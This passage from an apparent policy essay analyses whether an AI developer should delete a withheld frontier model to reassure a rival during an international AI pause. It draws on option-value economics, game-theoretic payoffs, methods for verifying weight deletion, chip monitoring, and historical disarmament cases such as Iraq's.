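By deleting the model before knowing whether B will cheat, A also gives up option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about natural land. A landowner who preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but building can't be undone. If the landowner will soon learn more about what the valley is worth, the expected benefit of building now should exceed that of preservation by enough to make up for the lost option value.

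Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in another 1974 paper, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two approaches are formally equivalent. In both, the option value is

average value of choosing after learning − value of the choice that looks best on average now.

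This can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and make the original choice.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a company that can spend $800 on a factory to make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's output is worth $1,100 on average, so building now makes $300. But waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386. The company should wait, even though building now would be profitable. Building immediately would be the better choice only if the factory cost less than $642.

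*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of waiting. In Pindyck's example, learning the price is worth about $114, but waiting a year costs about $27, so the company makes a net gain of $86 by waiting.

The same reasoning applies to A. With Gan's payoffs, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to A and a race 1.0. Suppose that B will pause only if A deletes its model, that there is a 30% chance B will then cheat, and that A would lose 3 by facing a cheating B without the model. Deleting it now is worth

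0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.15

on average, so it seems worthwhile. If A could find out whether B was honest before deciding, it would delete the model only for an honest B, which is worth 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Being able to wait would therefore be worth 0.9, six times as much as deleting the model now.

A probably can't wait on such good terms. Fisher stresses that an option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting. Pindyck notes that companies sometimes can't delay, for instance when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. A faces both problems. It would learn most about B's honesty during the pause, but B may refuse to begin one until A has deleted the model.

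Even a trial period might reveal little. In Gan's example, with the most monitoring that both sides would pay for, inspectors have a 72% chance of missing a breakout for six months. If they found nothing in that time, A should lower its estimate of the chance that B was cheating from 30% to only 23%. By then, a cheating B would have matched A's withheld model.

A would do better to seek information sooner. It could ask B to open its data centres to inspectors before the deletion, or put the model in custody, which would preserve some of A's ability to use it later. If B refused even to declare its chips, A would have learned something important without giving up the model.

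### How much must deletion help the pause?

If A has to decide without learning more, it can compare the benefit of deletion with the risk. A pause that holds is worth 1.5 more to A than a race, so deletion pays if

1.5 × the rise in the chance that the pause holds > the chance that B cheats × A's extra loss if it does.

The extra loss is how much worse A would do against a cheating B if it had deleted the model than if it had kept it. Gan's paper doesn't cover deletion, so only the payoffs used in this rule and in the table's figures come from it.

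| What A loses if B cheats | Size of the loss | Rise needed if the chance of cheating is 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A can only wait, when it could have raced for half of the control | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 3 points | 8 points | 13 points |
| A can only wait, when it could have won the race outright | 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6 | 11 points | 32 points | 53 points (impossible) |
| A thinks defeat is far worse than Gan's game assumes | 3 | 20 points | 60 points | 100 points (impossible) |

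The 2.2 in the second row is what a country gets if both sides race and it wins all the control, or 0.6 × (1 + 4) − 0.8. The third row is for a government that fears conquest or something close to it. In Gan's game, a country that loses control still keeps the full value of surviving, which many governments would consider too optimistic.

Two of the rises are impossible because the pause can't hold if B cheats. If there is a 50% chance that B will cheat after the deletion, the pause has at most a 50% chance of holding, so deletion can't raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points. The 60-point rise is possible but very demanding, because with a 30% chance of cheating, the pause would need less than a 10% chance of holding if A kept its model.

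The running example may come close to meeting that condition, because A and B will pay for enough monitoring only if A deletes its model. Deletion could therefore make a nearly hopeless pause workable, though the two sides might still race.

The rule leaves out what A loses even if B is honest, such as the chance to study the model. If those losses came to 0.15, every figure in the table would rise by ten points. If A expected to learn a lot from the model, deletion would have to help the pause considerably more.

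### Theft and the model's declining value

Keeping the model also risks theft. A pause would give B an extra reason to steal it, since running stolen weights would let B break out of the pause without a large training run that inspectors could find.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights by December 2025. It nevertheless describes closed models as attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. The participants gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but this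 worry is also common outside the industry.

Two incidents in 2026 showed how outsiders can get into a leading developer's systems. A few members of a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location from details hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the members supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports that in October, AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours.

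Neither incident is a known theft of weights. The chat group used Mythos where it was already running, and Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached any weights. A withheld model should also be harder to reach than Mythos was. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 companies. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He thought China must have obtained it too, but he was guessing. If A kept its model on an isolated network and nobody used it, A would have far fewer suppliers and employees to worry about.

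If a theft turned the pause into a race, A would lose 1.5, the same as in any other collapse of the pause. Each percentage point that deletion takes off the risk of such a theft therefore counts as one point in the break-even rule. If deletion has to make the pause eight points more likely to hold, removing an 8% risk of such a theft would be enough, even if deletion did not reassure B at all. If it has to make the pause 60 points more likely to hold, preventing theft would hardly ever be enough on its own to justify deletion. Deletion would also leave some of the risk, because B could steal A's code and methods and use them to train the model.

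The model also becomes less useful to A as others catch up. If B cheats, it matches the model in six months. Developers outside the pause may also match it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight one, and that this gap has lasted for several years. If the pause froze AI at the level of the best closed models and open-weight developers kept up their old pace, they would reach that level in about six months and match A's withheld model in about a year. By then A would lose little by deleting it, although the pause would probably be in trouble anyway.

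A withheld model should keep its lead longer than a released one because rivals can't distill it, which means training their own models on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of models including Claude, GPT and Gemini. Distillation might therefore help B reach the frozen level, but not the level of a model that nobody outside A can use.

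These changes might tempt A to postpone the deletion until the model is nearly worthless. But by then A could probably retrain it faster, so B would gain little from the deletion.

### Reassurance against deterrence

The break-even rule treats the chance that B cheats as fixed, but deletion can raise or lower it, and this is the central conflict in the proposal. Once B no longer fears a sudden breakout by A, it has more reason to keep the pause. But it also has more reason to cheat, because a breakout of its own is more likely to succeed.

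B is deterred only if it believes that A would respond to a breakout by restarting. In Gan's game, A gains from restarting if

0.6 × 4 × A's expected share of control > 0.6 + 0.2.

The left side is the value of the control A expects to win, multiplied by the 60% chance of surviving a race. On the right, 0.6 is the extra cost of development and 0.2 is the extra risk to A's survival, for a total of 0.8. If A expects half the control, the left side is 1.2, so A will restart. If A expects less than a third, it would rather let B win. If deletion put A that far behind, B could cheat without fearing a response, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

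Even if A is willing to restart, it may not be able to do so in time. In Gan's main example, a one-month restart delay lets the countries support the pause only until month 14.8, instead of month 18.9. If A can't compete with B until it has rebuilt its model, retraining acts as a restart delay. In the running example, deletion gives B six months plus A's retraining time to respond, but leaves A only 12 months minus that time. Both windows reach the critical 6.89 months only if retraining takes between about 0.9 and 5.1 months. Gan doesn't calculate this range, which depends on the running example's assumptions as well as on Gan's payoffs.

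The three-month retraining time gives each side nine months to respond, which is the best balance available. If A needed six months to retrain, B would have 12 months to respond, but A would have only six. B would find that deletion very reassuring, but it would leave A too exposed for the pause to work.

Deletion also lowers the level B has to pass, so A loses more response time than B gains. With a three-month retraining time, B's window grows from six months to nine, while A's shrinks from 18 to nine. A still has enough time in this example because it started with much more than it needed, but a developer with less to spare might not.

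The upper limit of 5.1 months may be too strict, because A's permitted models might be good enough to defend its networks or slow B down while A retrains. A's window would then be closer to 12 months, and a longer retraining time would be safe. The lower limit may be too generous, because A would do some of its other research while retraining. Both windows would shorten as stocks of chips grew during the pause.

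### Leaders, followers and equals

The effect of deletion also depends on the developer's position without the deleted model. The next table applies the same approach to four cases, all with a three-month retraining time. The arrows show how each window changes when the developer deletes its model. In the last case, both developers delete theirs.

| Who deletes | Rival's time to respond to a breakout by the deleting side | Deleting side's time to respond to a breakout by its rival | Are both windows long enough afterwards? |
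|---|---|---|---|
| A clear leader, whose permitted models are six months ahead of its rival's | 6 → 9 months | Over 12 → 12 months | Yes |
| A in the running example, which is level with B after the deletion | 6 → 9 months | 18 → 9 months | Yes |
| A follower, whose withheld model only matches the leader's permitted ones | 0 → 3 months | 12 → 9 months | No |
| Two equals, each with a model six months beyond the frozen level | 12 → 6 months | 12 → 6 months | No |

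A clear leader has the least to lose. If the follower cheats, it still needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to respond and can restart from its permitted models without rebuilding anything. The follower gets three more months to respond if a breakout by the leader becomes decisive after 12 months of progress, as Gan assumes.

Deletion can also help by making the stakes more equal. Gan finds that if two countries have equal windows, a pause is easiest to support when each expects a race to give it half the control. If A expects 60% with its withheld model and 50% without it, deletion would reduce the critical window from 11.15 to 6.89 months, because B would gain more from the pause and have less reason to cheat.

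Deletion can weaken A too much. If A expected only 45% after the deletion, it would be more tempted to cheat than B. B would then need a window of 8.94 months, and the nine months in the running example would barely be enough. At 40%, B would need 11.15 months, and the pause would fail.

A follower that deletes its model gives up more than a leader would, and the deletion does less to reassure its rival. As long as the follower has a model as good as the leader's permitted ones, it can overtake the leader with almost any further progress. Deletion delays this only by the time the follower needs to retrain, which would have to be at least 6.89 months to give the leader enough time. The follower would also expect a smaller share of control from a race, so it would have more reason to cheat. The parties might do better to let the follower keep its model and freeze both sides at that model's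 level.

If two equal sides both delete their withheld models, each has less time to discover that the other is cheating. This result is more surprising, because deletion by both sides seems fair and leaves neither behind the other. While both have their withheld models, either one needs 12 months to get 12 months ahead of the other. After both delete them, a cheat needs three months to rebuild its model and six more to get 12 months beyond the frozen level. Its rival needs three of those nine months to rebuild its own model, so it has only six months to discover the breakout.

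That conclusion depends on what makes a breakout decisive. If the danger is that one side gains a lead over the other, two evenly matched sides are safer keeping their models. If the danger is that a side reaches a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to disable any country's defences, they are safer deleting them, because each would then need three more months to reach that level.

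## Can anyone verify that every copy is gone?

These response windows assume that a developer that announces a deletion has kept no copy of its model. Nobody can yet prove this to a suspicious rival. In the running example, inspectors could watch A, the developer with the withheld model, erase every copy it shows them, but no test can establish that A has nothing hidden elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

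A has to find and erase the copies it knows about, which is tedious but possible. It also has to persuade B that it hasn't kept a secret copy. B can only judge how likely such a copy is and how much use A could get from it.

### Erasing the known copies

Barnett puts the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, and a model with a trillion weights takes up about two. Copies accumulate in several places:

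- Training leaves checkpoints. A developer that saved one every six hours during a 90-day run would make 360 of them, although it would probably keep only some.
- Every running copy sits in the memory of a group of chips. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory holds less than a tenth of a two-terabyte model, so each copy needs about a dozen chips. A cluster of 12,000 chips could hold 1,000 copies.
- Storage systems often make backups automatically and keep them at another site.
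- A developer that rents computing power from a cloud partner may not know which of the partner's drives hold its files.

An ordinary delete command usually removes only the record of where a file is and leaves its contents on the drive. The usual American guidance on erasing data properly is SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the three methods in it, which would suit a model's weights to different degrees:

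| Method | What it involves | Use for a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting the storage that users can reach | Stops casual recovery, which is too little for a rival state |
| Purge | Stronger techniques, such as destroying encryption keys | Can make many copies unreadable at once |
| Destroy | Shredding or burning the device | Inspectors can watch, but the developer loses the drives |

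The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The parties to a pause would have to agree on that level. A state laboratory can recover more than an ordinary thief, so B would probably insist on purging or destruction.

If A had encrypted every stored copy of the weights with one key, destroying the key would make all of them unreadable, including forgotten backups. This technique is called cryptographic erase. NIST (2025) expanded its guidance on it in the new revision and clarified when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long, so it is even easier to copy than the weights.

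Cryptographic erase also misses any copy that A ever stored without encryption, and any copy in use. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, AI chips hold weights unencrypted in main memory even when the chips' built-in security features are on, because encrypting that memory would slow the model too much. Those copies vanish when the chips lose power, so A would also have to switch the chips off.

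Overwriting and shredding, unlike destroying a key, work only on devices that somebody has identified. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume in their draft that an organisation knows where its information is, and warn that an organisation that doesn't will probably lose control of some of it. Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, notes that the revision separates verification, which confirms that an erasing operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data is gone. A certificate then records details such as the device's serial number and the method used. Like the sworn statements that the FTC accepted, the certificate covers only what the developer chose to list.

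B also needs to know that the erased files contained the withheld model and not a weaker one. Inspectors could check this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the contents change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes running a model in a protected part of a chip, which also calculates the hash of the model's weights. B could test the model there, record the hash, and later compare it with the hash of the files A was about to destroy. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this kind of check as medium and expect it to take one to four years to develop.

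Verification might not have to reveal how to build a similar model. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a way to run code on data they kept secret from one another, after all three had inspected the code. Harack thinks current technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it against a determined great power.

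### Proving that a device is empty

Inspectors could also make a device prove that it no longer stores any of its old data. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the idea in 2010, in what *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) calls the earliest software-based protocol for secure erasure. It works like this:

1. The inspector generates enough random data to fill the device's entire memory and sends it to the device.
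2. The device writes the random data over everything it was storing.
3. The device calculates a short code from the contents of its memory and returns it. The last part of the random data serves as a key for this calculation, so the device can't start until everything has arrived.
4. The inspector, who has kept the random data, repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match.

The method works because random data can't be compressed. If the device keeps some of its old data, it doesn't have room for all the random data it needs to calculate the code.

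*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes an even simpler version, in which the inspector asks for all of the random data back. A device that kept *k* bits of its old contents would have to guess *k* bits of the new data, and would succeed with a probability of 2^(−*k*). That probability is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and less than one in 10^30 for 100 bits. A two-terabyte model takes up 16 trillion bits.

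Sending so much random data is slow. Filling one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) over a 10-gigabit link would take more than nine days, and filling 100 petabytes would take two and a half years. Inspectors could use many links at once. They could also use a protocol that Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed in 2011, in which the inspector sends only a short random number. The device must expand this number into a table that fills its memory, then quickly answer questions about the table's entries. A device that hadn't stored the table would take too long to compute the answers.

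A related technique, proof of space, lets a server prove that it has set aside a certain amount of storage, but it is a poor substitute for a proof of erasure. According to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), current versions need memory on the order of *m* log *m* to prove that a server is storing an amount *m*, so old data could survive in much of the memory.

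Proofs of erasure usually also require the device to be isolated during the test, because another machine could help it answer. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* reports that every software-based protocol up to 2019 assumed this isolation. Inspectors could probably ensure it for a disconnected server in a guarded room.

But even a perfect proof covers only one device. If somebody copied the weights to another drive the day before the test, the device would pass and the copy would still exist.

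### Certified deletion with quantum states

Quantum physics allows a stronger guarantee for some kinds of data. In *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020), Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam describe a way to encrypt a message in quantum particles, such as photons, so that the recipient can later prove that it has destroyed the message.

The recipient holds the particles but doesn't yet have the key. To delete the message, it measures every particle in a prescribed way and reports the results. The sender secretly prepared some of the particles so that their results are known in advance, and checks the report against them. The other particles protect the message, and measuring them the same way destroys the information needed to read it. The recipient can't tell the two groups apart, so it can't report the right results while sparing the message. If its results pass the check, the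 message stays unreadable even if the recipient later gets the key.

The scheme works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, but weights are ordinary bits that anyone with access can copy. The scheme also protects a message that its holder has never been able to read, whereas A has had its own weights in readable form since training began. Moving them into quantum storage now would not delete any copies A had already made.

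### Why B can't rule out a covert copy

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a country can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but will struggle to prove it doesn't. This asymmetry affects most agreements. After destroying weapons without witnesses, Iraq had trouble proving they were gone. Harack and colleagues consider it "extremely difficult" to show that nobody has copied a piece of data.

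Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to convince other countries that every copy is gone, even if it is true. Ordinary training places the weights on many chips and saves them many times. The developer also controls the hardware, so it could extract the weights far more easily than an outside thief. If outsiders begin monitoring the developer only after training, copies may already be elsewhere.

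Having inspectors present from the start would help. Harack and colleagues describe a digital perimeter, a boundary around a data centre that data can't cross without the other side noticing. One version encrypts everything that leaves so that nobody can read it without keys from both sides. If A had trained its model inside such a perimeter, B could destroy its own key and make any copies that had left the data centre useless, without trusting A. This goes beyond what Harack and colleagues propose, and they warn that a perimeter alone can't provide very high certainty. The perimeter would also have to be in place before training, so it can't help with a model that A has already finished.

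Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because controlling one afterwards would be much harder. For a model that already exists, Barnett recommends monitoring what the developer runs and watching for attempts to move the weights. Both would still be necessary after a deletion.

A covert copy can do only limited harm to B, though, because it saves A only the time needed to retrain the model. That time shrinks as the pause goes on, so verification matters most at the beginning.

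### Who might reveal a covert copy?

A could begin by giving B an inventory of every system that has held the weights, including who had access to each one and when A erased it. Harack and colleagues note that verification usually starts with declarations like this, because they contain concrete claims that inspectors can check. Inspectors then look for omissions and contradictions. To go undetected, a false inventory would have to match purchase records, access logs and the memories of A's staff.

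Staff may be the best source of evidence about whether any copies remain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification. Three use security features built into chips, or devices that monitor the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees, and national intelligence work. Governments could start using these three soonest because they need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie.

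A covert copy is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it during the pause, whatever the others do, five people would give a 23% chance of exposure. If each had only a 1% chance of reporting it, 23 people would have to know before the chance of exposure passed 20%. A secret frontier training run would need a large staff, but a few people could keep a copy of a file. More would have to know once A started using the model in its research.

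Intelligence agencies might notice the model in use. Scher and Thiergart think they could often infer how capable a country's AI is from its effects on the economy, but they expect AI development and hacking to be harder to detect. Those two uses would matter most in a breakout. Baker and colleagues write that intelligence findings are hard for third parties to check. B might be certain that A had kept a copy but unable to convince anyone else without exposing its source.

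### Monitoring the chips that could run it

A copy of the weights can't be run without chips, and chips are much easier to find than files. But running a model takes few chips, which makes them harder to find. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, be allowed only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could still hold a one-terabyte model. The limit is mainly meant to prevent training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would need more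 invasive controls on running it.

But a single copy on 16 chips wouldn't give A much of a lead. To speed up its research substantially, A would have to run the model for many researchers and AI agents at once, which takes far more chips. Harack and colleagues point out that fewer chips are left for secret work when inspectors can account for more of a known stock. Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of it. If A had a million chips and inspectors could account for 99%, the remaining 10,000 could run more than 800 copies of a two-terabyte model. At 99.9%, the remaining 1,000 could run about 80.

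Inspectors would also have to confirm that A wasn't running the withheld model in one of its declared data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and timestamp for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later require A to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inspectors can reproduce a model's calculations exactly, including rounding errors, even on a different type of Nvidia chip. If A claimed to be running a permitted model but was using the withheld one, the inspectors' results shouldn't match A's.

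These methods reveal little about chips that A hasn't declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes such chips from its scope. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes attaching secure devices to AI chips to check how developers use them, but acknowledges that these devices reveal nothing about data centres without them. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a smaller operation might escape notice.

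Developers could make copies of future models less useful. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests building models that run only on particular hardware, so that anyone who got a leaked copy would struggle to use it. A developer could still use its own secret copy unless somebody else controlled the hardware.

### How soon could these measures work?

Several of the studies estimate how difficult their proposals would be, but none of the estimates is specifically about deletion. The last column therefore describes what each measure could do about a covert copy.

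| Measure | Estimate | Effect on a covert copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High feasibility, under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) | Someone who knows about the copy might report it |
| Interviews with AI staff | High feasibility, under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) | Accomplices might contradict each other |
| Keeping weights in the data centre that trained them | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Stops new copies from leaving, but doesn't reveal old ones |
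| Restrictions on nearly all of the world's AI chips | Medium feasibility, 2–6 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Leaves few places to run the copy |
| Verified rules on computing in data centres | Not possible in 2025, but possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Reveals use of the copy in known data centres |

Scher and Thiergart think restricting chips may be feasible, though very difficult, if a model needs more than about 64 leading chips, but is probably infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware.

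Most of these measures won't get closer to being usable unless somebody works on them. In April 2026, Harack still thought a robust verification system needed a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. If a pause began in 2027, the parties would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about this, because they think greater access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Their argument is more convincing for counting chips than for finding a copy of the model's weights.

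### Would the risk of exposure deter a faker?

B may not need certainty if A has enough to lose. Cankaya's work concerns developers that comply with monitoring only when it is likely to catch them. Suppose that A is one of these and considers faking the deletion. As in the earlier signalling example, being believed is worth 2. A would keep its model, so the pretence would cost it almost nothing unless somebody exposed it. If exposure would cost A 10, the risk deters A when

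chance of exposure × 10 > 2,

which means the chance of exposure has to be above 20%. If the penalty were only 4, the chance would have to be above 50%. It would also have to be above 50% if the penalty stayed at 10 but being believed were worth 5.

A penalty of 10 would be hard to arrange. With Gan's payoffs, a country loses only 1.5 if a mutual pause turns into a race, so most of the penalty would have to come from something else, such as sanctions or a very large deposit that A would forfeit.

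The exposure also has to happen before A has won. A 20% total chance of exposure over a three-year pause requires a chance of about 0.6% a month. If A planned to complete its breakout within six months, reaching the same 20% in that time would require about 3.7% a month.

A heavy penalty can also discourage honest developers. If A overlooked an old backup and inspectors found it, the mistake would look like fraud. In the signalling example, a sincere developer gains 1 by deleting its model. A 5% chance of losing 10 over a forgotten backup would halve that gain on average, and a 10% chance would wipe it out. The agreement should allow developers time to report and erase forgotten copies without punishment.

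### What B learns from a clean inspection

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A has kept a copy, and that an inspection would catch half of the developers that had kept one. The inspectors find nothing. Out of 100 developers in A's position, 70 would have deleted their models and passed. The other 30 would have kept a copy, and 15 of them would have passed too. So 15 of the 85 that passed would still have a copy, and B should lower its estimate from 30% to about 18%.

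The result depends heavily on how good the inspection is. An inspection that would catch only 5% of fakers, which may be more realistic for a file on a single drive, should lower B's estimate only to 29%. One that would catch 90% should lower it to 4%.

A second, equally good inspection would lower B's estimate from 18% to about 10%, but only if it were independent of the first. Inspectors who repeated the first search would probably miss any copy the first one missed. B would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with A's engineers or a count of A's chips.

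In the running example, the monitoring that both sides will pay for deters A only if the model is gone. After a declared deletion and a clean inspection, there is only an 18% chance that A still has a covert copy. That risk might be acceptable, since it is much better than A openly keeping the model, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might still refuse.

### Unequal openness

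A covert copy is more likely to be exposed in the United States than in China. American engineers can talk to journalists, and American courts and legislators can demand documents. An engineer in China who wanted to reveal a secret state project would have fewer people to tell and would face much greater risks.

Suppose a faked deletion has a 30% chance of being exposed in the United States and a 5% chance in China. If faking brings a benefit of 2 and exposure a penalty of 10, the risk would deter the United States from faking but not China. Hearing no reports of a hidden copy would also be better evidence of a real deletion in the United States. If each country initially saw a 30% chance that the other was faking and then heard nothing, China should lower its estimate to 23%, but the United States only to 29%.

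So an American deletion would be easier to believe than a Chinese one. This helps if only an American developer has a model to delete. If both countries have to delete models, China would get better evidence than the United States, and American officials might refuse the deal for that reason.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that other countries could guarantee asylum to whistleblowers and give them a way to report violations that works even under intense state surveillance. They also suggest that international inspectors could interview AI researchers on neutral ground. An engineer whose relatives are still in the country would nevertheless take a great risk by speaking up.

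More frequent inspections in the less open country could also make up for the lack of leaks, but its government would probably be the most reluctant to allow them. Harack and colleagues point out, for example, that a military dependent on AI chips won't want a rival to know where they all are.

Openness also varies within the United States. Barnett expects that countries may be unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that the US government had kept a copy of A's model at a classified site, where reporters and most of A's employees would never see it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. The two countries would have even more reason to suspect each other of hiding weights, which take up much less space.

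## What happened when states destroyed weapons to reassure others?

Governments have long suspected each other of hiding weapons they claimed to have given up. Iraq, South Africa, the United States and Libya gave up weapons or weapons programmes in the decades after 1969. Reassuring a rival was seldom their main reason, but each needed others to believe the weapons were gone.

| State | What it gave up | Who could check | Did others believe it? | What it lost later |
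|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Chemical and biological weapons and missiles it had hidden | Nobody at the time, and UN inspectors afterwards | No | The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons Iraq no longer had |
| South Africa, by 1991 | Six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh | International inspectors, after the event | Yes | Very little |
| United States, from 1969 | All its biological weapons | No international inspectors | Soviet weapons scientists did not | Very little, although the Soviet Union built a large secret arsenal |
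| Libya, from 2003 | A nuclear programme that had not produced a weapon, and chemical weapons | International inspectors, the United States and Britain | Mostly | Possibly some protection against foreign intervention in 2011 |

### Iraq's secret destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors oversee their destruction. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq hid two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

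Iraq's leaders soon changed their minds. In late June 1991, nuclear inspectors brought back pictures suggesting that Iraq was hiding equipment, although guards had fired warning shots over their heads. Fearing another war, the leadership gave a senior weapons scientist, Mahmud Bilal, 48 hours to destroy every hidden chemical and biological munition. He replied that this was impossible, and most of the destruction took place in July. These details come from the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched for the weapons after the 2003 invasion. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile that year, though it relied heavily on Bilal's account.

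Iraq destroyed some of its banned weapons in secret to hide its earlier violation, and said it had destroyed many of the records too. Inspectors later had to dig for evidence. For example, Iraq claimed to have destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents. Inspectors had accounted for 128 of them by March 2003, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection body for Iraq from 1999. Inspectors never confirmed how much of the nerve agent VX Iraq had destroyed. But they had watched Iraq destroy about 22,000 filled chemical munitions between 1991 and 1994, so they didn't have to rely on Iraq's account of those.

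The rush also led Bilal's team to forget ten tons of an ingredient for mustard gas, which they burned a month after the rest. A developer deleting weights in a hurry might similarly overlook an old backup.

Iraq made its true claims harder to believe by mixing them with lies. It denied having had a biological weapons programme and said it had only studied VX in the laboratory. In July 1995, after inspectors had investigated its large imports of material for growing bacteria, it admitted producing biological agents in bulk. The next year it admitted making 3.9 tons of VX. In 1999 UN inspectors reported that they had revised their earlier favourable conclusions, most of which they had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

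Foreign intelligence had helped little with the biological programme. None of the suspected sites that governments named to inspectors turned out to be part of it, and governments did not name three plants that had made biological agents. Import records were more useful, which is somewhat encouraging for inspectors who would have to look for a covert copy of the weights by counting chips.

By late 2002, Iraq was cooperating closely. Kelley (2023), who worked as a nuclear inspector in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that his colleagues thoroughly documented the absence of any Iraqi nuclear programme. But two weeks before the invasion, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) still devoted more than 100 pages to open questions about Iraq's other weapons.

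Kelley says the United States pressed nuclear inspectors to declare issues unsettled, choosing minor ones that the inspectors would probably never resolve. A party that wanted to leave a pause could use gaps in the evidence of a deletion in the same way.

Even occupying Iraq did not settle every question about its weapons. The Iraq Survey Group's experts fully examined less than a quarter of one percent of more than 10,000 weapons caches. Iraqi officials also gave them conflicting accounts of 550 mustard gas shells that Iraq said it had lost. The group's leader, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that he believed no stocks remained but could not say so definitively, RFE/RL reported.

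Iraq may not have wanted everyone to believe that it had destroyed its weapons. Former officials told American interrogators that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have them. Kelley rejects the idea that Iraq was deliberately ambiguous, because its government made it clear that all nuclear work had stopped and helped inspectors confirm this. If the officials were right, Saddam was trying to reassure one enemy while deterring another. The US government might face a similar problem if it wanted China to believe that an American company had deleted its best model, but wanted other hostile states to fear that the model still existed.

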